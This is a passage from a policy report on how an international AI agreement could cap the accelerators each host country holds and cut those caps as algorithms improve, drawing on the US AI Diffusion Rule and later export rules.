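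Nearly all of that came from two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports that most of the other methods tested gave the same small gain at every size, less than tenfold in all. The FLOP used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year over the same period. Most of the seemingly steady progress from new ideas may therefore have come from these two innovations, which gave larger gains as training runs grew.

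If this is right, methods lose some of their advantage in smaller runs, so the threshold would fall more slowly as it got lower. An agreement that froze the size of training runs would then also freeze much of the measured progress.

The evidence is suggestive but weak. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 extrapolates the curves by five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on better data or on post-training. There are also some signs that developers can advance with limited hardware. Export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to the best chips, yet its V3 model was close to the frontier after a final training run of only 2.8 million hours on H800 accelerators, a restricted version of the H100. Ho notes that capabilities rose in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training computation.

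The next table shows how a cap of 13,000 would fall at slower rates. The first three rates are illustrative, and the last is Ho's conversion of Gundlach and colleagues' result into a yearly rate.

| Yearly factor | Cap after 5 years | Cap after 20 years | Years until the cap is 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 8,100 | 1,900 | 70 |
| 1.2× | 5,200 | 340 | 37 |
| 1.5× | 1,700 | 4 | 17 |
| 2.23× | 240 | 0 | 8 |

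If a research ban mostly worked, and slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, a fixed set of hosts would be workable for a while. The number of hosts would have to grow from 20 to 29 in two years, instead of to 180. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and over twenty years even 1.2-fold annual progress would require cutting the cap by 97%.

### If dangerous models need more computation than assumed

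The cap could also be too low, because the true threshold may be higher than the numbers used here. If developers have been training models to do well on tests, real capability has risen more slowly than estimated. The most dangerous abilities might also appear only in very large runs, however good the algorithms, as would be expected if Gundlach and colleagues' findings hold at larger sizes.

A threshold of 10^27 FLOP would raise the cap tenfold. Gains in algorithmic efficiency would use up that margin in about two years at a threefold annual rate, and in ten months at a 16-fold rate. The parties could keep the higher cap for longer only if they also slowed algorithmic research.

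A working ban would make it easier to justify loosening the caps, because the parties could train increasingly large models under supervision and see whether their capability increased predictably.

A cap would be much easier to raise than to lower. Most hosts would gladly install more accelerators, but lowering the cap would require each host to give up machines that its companies and citizens are using, and a government thinking of seizing those machines would be the least willing to comply. So the parties would do better to start with a low cap and raise it as evidence comes in than to start high and count on every host to cut back later.

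## Writing caps into rules and revising them

The parties to an agreement would have to write their caps into rules and keep revising the numbers. No government seems to have published caps meant to limit how much could be seized. The nearest precedent is a US export rule from January 2025, which capped the AI computing power that most countries could buy. The US government dropped it four months later, but its drafters had to make several of the same choices.

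### The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, in 2025. Buyers in the United States and 18 favoured places, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could get advanced accelerators with few restrictions. The bureau would normally refuse sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, and it set a cap for each remaining country.

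The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. TPP multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the cap was equal to about 50,000 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, gives the same figure. (The other conversions, times and caps below are this report's arithmetic.)

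The bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap, and refuse them afterwards. It wanted buyers in these countries to be able to develop any AI model "short of the frontier". If a government gave Washington suitable assurances about protecting the accelerators, its country's cap could rise by up to 100%.

Companies that passed a security review could get limits of their own. One kind of approval let a company install up to 633 million TPP in a single country in early 2025 and 5,064 million in 2027, equal to about 40,000 and 320,000 H100s. The bureau chose these figures to keep such companies about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

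Companies based in the favoured countries could instead get a worldwide approval with percentage limits. They could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

### Testing the caps against a seizure

The rule was meant to keep accelerators and models from being diverted to countries such as China through theft or resale. It was not meant to stop a host government from taking the accelerators on its own territory. It did require approved companies to have "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips", but a company's guards could do little against the host government's army.

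The limits still make a useful test case, because they are real numbers that a government was prepared to enforce.

| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | H100s | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's yearly allowance without a licence | 1,700 | 1.9 years |
| Country cap | 50,000 | 23 days |
| Country cap, doubled | 100,000 | 11.7 days |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 40,000 | 29 days |
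| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 320,000 | 3.7 days |

With a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the country cap is low enough if other states respond within about 23 days, so a 7-day response leaves a wide margin. The cap is somewhat too high for a 30-day response, for which the largest safe share is 39,000 accelerators, and nearly four times too high for a 90-day response.

The country cap also left out much of what a government could seize. Accelerators sold to approved companies did not count towards it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In 2027 a country with two approved companies could therefore have hosted 690,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 1.7 days. The bureau also did not count accelerators that arrived before 2025.

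The percentage limits were looser still. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each had put 7% of its computing power in the same country, that country would have hosted about a million H100-equivalents. A percentage limit also allows more chips as a company's fleet grows, so it doesn't hold the number at a safe level.

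The country cap stayed flat for three years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, by the end of 2027 the same 50,000 H100s could match in 21 hours the result of a training run that took 23 days at the start of 2025. The offer to double the cap in return for a government's assurances makes sense as a guard against smuggling, which that government can police. Against seizure, the assurances depend on the government keeping its word, and it is the only party that could carry out a seizure.

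### Withdrawal and what came next

American allies and AI companies objected strongly to the rule, arguing that it could weaken competitiveness and innovation, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a law-firm alert. TechRound, citing The Register, reports that firms warned of customers turning to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 the bureau, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the bureau as calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler replacement.

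Of these objections, the warning about Chinese suppliers is the most relevant to an international agreement. Sellers can impose a cap only while buyers cannot get accelerators elsewhere. An agreement would need to include China, the main alternative supplier, to avoid the same weakness as the Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not issue a replacement with country caps. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, loosened the controls on China. The bureau had been refusing nearly all sales of advanced accelerators there, but it then agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case.

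That rule does limit volume. The total processing power of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what American customers have received of the same product. The bureau wanted to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States, so the limit depends on the balance between the two countries, not on how quickly the chips could reach a training threshold. If American customers had received a million chips as fast as an H100, China could receive half a million, which would reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.3 days. Each additional qualifying product would add its own allowance.

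A broader framework reached the draft stage in February 2026. It set licensing tiers by planned computing capacity, with the lightest treatment for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators. It then disappeared from the government's tracking system, and an official said it had never gone beyond an early stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Revokes Controversial AI Hardware Export Rule*.

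The bureau formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, in a new rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the new rule, which requires suppliers to get a licence to send accelerators to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies based in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The bureau adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work. A seizure cap should do the same, because linked sites can train one model together.

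The 12 million figure triggers a licence requirement rather than setting a ceiling, and it counts accelerators by who uses them, not where they are. The same rule requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies, but sets no total for any of these countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to that list.

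Under the US rules, the duty to get permission follows accelerators after delivery, which could be useful in an agreement on caps. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre abroad may therefore need a licence if it starts using its existing accelerators in a restricted way. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) casts doubt on whether the bureau has the legal authority for all of this, because the bureau previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules. A treaty would avoid that problem if each host country passed the restriction as its own law.

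### Counting chips, processing power or memory

The simplest cap is a number of chips, which inspectors can count and a host can't dispute. But chips get faster, and a host allowed 50,000 would replace old ones with the fastest it could buy. A chip just under the January 2026 rule's upper limit of 21,000 TPP has about a third more processing power than an H100, and the newest accelerators are well above that limit.

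Processing power is a better unit because a training threshold is a number of operations. If the cap is a total in TPP or H100-equivalents, the parties can calculate a breakout time directly, and a host that installs faster chips has to install fewer of them.

The parties would still need to define which chips count. The Diffusion Rule's country caps covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if they packed a lot of processing power into a small area. A country could in principle have collected 165,000 larger, slower chips just under the 4,800 line, with the combined processing power of 50,000 H100s, without using any of its cap. Training on them would be clumsy and use a lot of electricity. An agreement could set a lower line, or treat a host's weaker chips as hidden compute and subtract them from its cap.

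Someone also has to check that a chip is as slow as its maker claims. For sales to China, the January 2026 rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples from each shipment for processing power, memory and connection speeds. Parties that distrust each other might want two laboratories, one chosen by each side. They should also count a chip at the full speed of its hardware if only software limits its speed, because a host that seized the chip could try to remove the limit.

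Memory matters mainly for running models, because a chip has to read much of the model from memory to produce each piece of an answer. The January 2026 rule therefore limits both each chip's processing power and the speed at which it reads memory, but the 50% volume limit counts only processing power.

A second cap, on memory, would restrict a host that wanted to run thousands of copies of a seized model, but it would equally restrict the services that justify keeping a pool. Replacing older chips with Nvidia's Blackwell line gives more capacity to run agents for the same processing power, and a memory cap would reduce that gain. Nobody has worked out how much hostile inference is dangerous, so the parties would have no basis for choosing a limit. It seems better to cap processing power and record memory in the registry, so that a memory limit can be added if evidence for one appears.

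### Scheduled cuts and periodic reviews

Under the Diffusion Rule, the bureau published company limits for three years ahead to give the industry some predictability, and planned to set later limits each year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. The published limits rose eightfold because they were meant to keep companies a constant distance behind a growing frontier, whereas a cap meant to guard against seizure has to fall over time.

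Suppose the parties review the cap every January. The cap they set has to be safe until the following January, so it must allow for a year of progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the cap has to be a third of what would be safe on the day of the review.

The table gives the cap to set now for different intervals between reviews. It starts from the 13,000 accelerators that are safe today for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a 90-day response. The lowest rate, 1.2, represents a mostly effective ban on algorithmic research.

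| Yearly factor | Review every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 12,400 | 11,900 | 10,800 | 9,000 |
| 3× | 9,900 | 7,500 | 4,300 | 1,400 |
| 6× | 8,300 | 5,300 | 2,200 | 360 |
| 10× | 7,300 | 4,100 | 1,300 | 130 |
| 16× | 6,500 | 3,250 | 810 | 51 |

Frequent reviews let hosts keep more accelerators, but fewer than the table shows, because hosts need time to carry out each cut. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to consolidate their accelerators. If each later cut also took 120 days, the cap at threefold progress would be about 3,000 instead of 4,300 under a yearly review, and about 6,900 instead of 9,900 under a three-monthly review.

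A fixed schedule would lower the caps without a meeting. To match threefold yearly progress, each host would remove about 9% of its accelerators every month. Everyone would know the numbers years ahead, so companies could plan purchases around them.

A schedule's weakness is that it depends on a forecast. The Diffusion Rule's limit of 320,000 H100s per company in 2027 implies that the bureau expected the most advanced training to need about that many in early 2026. By Epoch AI's count, the largest single site already had 300,000 in June 2025. If site size is a fair guide, growth was roughly half a year ahead of a forecast made only five months earlier. Algorithmic progress is harder to forecast than construction, and a sudden discovery would make any schedule of small cuts too slow.

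The best approach is probably to combine automatic monthly cuts with a yearly review that could slow them if progress turned out slower than expected, and an emergency review that could speed them up. The automatic cuts matter most because they continue if the parties stop talking to each other.

### Who may change the figure

The US government could set the Diffusion Rule's numbers without asking the countries they applied to, and drop them just as easily after a change of administration. Host countries under an agreement would want more say, and some assurance that their rivals' caps would not disappear after an election.

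The MIRI draft gives each member of its Executive Council a veto. The veto's effect on a cap depends on what happens when members disagree. If the old figure stands until the council changes it, a single member can block every cut. With threefold progress in a year, a year of deadlock at 13,000 accelerators would reduce a 90-day breakout time to 30 days. If the figure falls automatically, a single member can keep the cuts in place, because stopping them would need everyone's consent.

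The threat of a veto would also affect the original negotiation, because the United States and China would each expect to be outvoted on some future cut, and neither is likely to sign without a way to prevent that. They seem more likely to accept an automatic schedule written into the treaty than a committee that can lower their caps by majority vote.

Speeding up the cuts after a sudden discovery is harder because there would be no time for a long argument. The draft's technical body could have the power to order a faster cut, or a minority of the parties could, as in the more centralised design, where perhaps 30% of members could trigger the off-switches. A group of rivals could abuse either power by claiming to have evidence of a discovery in order to damage a competitor's AI industry. To reduce that risk, the parties could apply every emergency cut to all hosts in equal proportion, so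 that those who voted for it would also lose accelerators, and let it expire after a few months unless the council confirmed it.

Hosts should not be the only ones voting on cap revisions. With twenty hosts, 173 of the 193 members of the United Nations would have no accelerators from the pool. They would be exposed to the danger and gain little from a higher cap. The hosts all benefit from keeping more accelerators, and they could easily agree that progress had slowed and the cuts could stop.

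### Removing accelerators above a lowered cap

If a cap falls from 13,000 to 4,300 accelerators, a host at the old cap has 8,700 too many, or nearly 1,100 eight-accelerator servers. The host could move them abroad, switch them off or destroy them.

Moving surplus accelerators to another host is attractive because nobody loses the hardware. Under the MIRI draft, a transfer needs 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Under the Diffusion Rule, accelerators that left a country stopped counting towards its cap. But better algorithms lower every host's cap at once, so the other hosts would also have surplus to move. Moving works when new hosts join, or when one host's cap falls because other states have become slower to respond to that host. Each shipment also creates an opportunity for theft.

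Switching accelerators off is quick and easy to reverse, so it suits an emergency cut that may turn out to be a mistake. It gives little protection against seizure, because the host can switch them on again. Inspectors could remove the network equipment or power supplies and store them in another country, which would add days or weeks to the host's start-up delay, depending on how easily it could find replacements.

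Only destruction removes the accelerators permanently, and it is expensive. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 8,700 surplus accelerators would have cost around $270 million. For twenty hosts the total would be $5.4 billion in the first year, although used hardware would be worth less. Private companies would own much of the hardware and expect compensation. The parties could pay into a fund before the first cut so that disputes over money did not delay the process.

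Normal wear could provide some of the cuts needed to offset better algorithms. If accelerators last about five years, roughly a fifth of them fail or retire each year. The Diffusion Rule let countries replace failed accelerators, because these no longer counted towards the cap. If an agreement banned replacements instead, the stock would shrink by about 20% a year without anyone destroying accelerators. That is enough if algorithms improve 1.2-fold a year, which requires a yearly cut of 17%. If they improve threefold a year, the required cut is 67%, and wear would cover less than a third of it.

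A host might refuse to make the cuts for ordinary reasons. Its hospitals and companies would be using the accelerators. Its government might doubt the evidence for the cuts, especially if that evidence was secret or came from a rival's intelligence service, or might suspect that other hosts were hiding accelerators. It could let the inspectors stay, keep running permitted services and miss the deadline. The other parties would find it hard to justify a military strike over that, but the host's breakout time would be much shorter than they had planned for.

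A government considering seizure would have a further reason to refuse a cut. The accelerators it hosts would be most dangerous between a discovery and the cut that followed, so announcing a large cut would give the government a deadline for seizing them. Small monthly cuts create less of this pressure because no single cut makes much difference to what the host could do.

Withholding supplies would be a weak penalty. The November 2026 rule requires data centres already serving companies from embargoed countries to get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". That threat may work on a data centre that wants to grow, but a host under a falling cap is not supposed to buy more accelerators, so losing access to them would do it little harm. The agreement would need penalties that affect the host sooner, such as stopping the licences that keep its existing accelerators running,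 if that technology was ready. It could also set a date after which the other parties would treat any surplus not yet removed as a seizure.

### What a published cap reveals

The cap is calculated from the training threshold and the response time, so anyone who knows the cap and one of the two can work out the other. Someone who knows only the cap can work out only the ratio of threshold to response time. A country limited to 13,000 accelerators could reach 10^25 FLOP in 9 days, 10^26 in 90 days or 10^27 in about two and a half years, and the parties might have had any of these pairs in mind. An undisclosed safety factor would make even that ratio uncertain.

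Keeping the threshold secret would achieve little, because an agreement that bans training runs above a certain size has to make that size public so that developers can obey it. A government planning a secret project would therefore learn from the ban roughly how large a run the others considered dangerous.

Differences between hosts are more sensitive. If eighteen countries have caps of 39,000 and two have caps of 13,000, readers can tell that the parties expect to need three times as long to stop those two. A host with an unusually low cap might conclude that the others suspect it of hiding accelerators, or that they have poor plans for attacking it. Giving all twenty the lower cap would hide these differences, but the pool could then hold only 260,000 accelerators instead of about 730,000.

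A sudden cut can also reveal a discovery. If the parties reduced every cap to a seventh of its level, other researchers would infer that somebody had found a much better training method and would start looking for it. Regular cuts on a published schedule would not reveal this.

The US government published nearly everything about the Diffusion Rule, including the figures, the reasoning behind the company limits and a dashboard of how much of its cap each country had used. If the parties similarly published the threshold, the formula and the caps, each could check that the others' caps followed from the same formula. They could keep their estimates of hidden compute and their military plans secret. Readers could still infer something about those estimates from the caps, so some governments would probably object to the formula.
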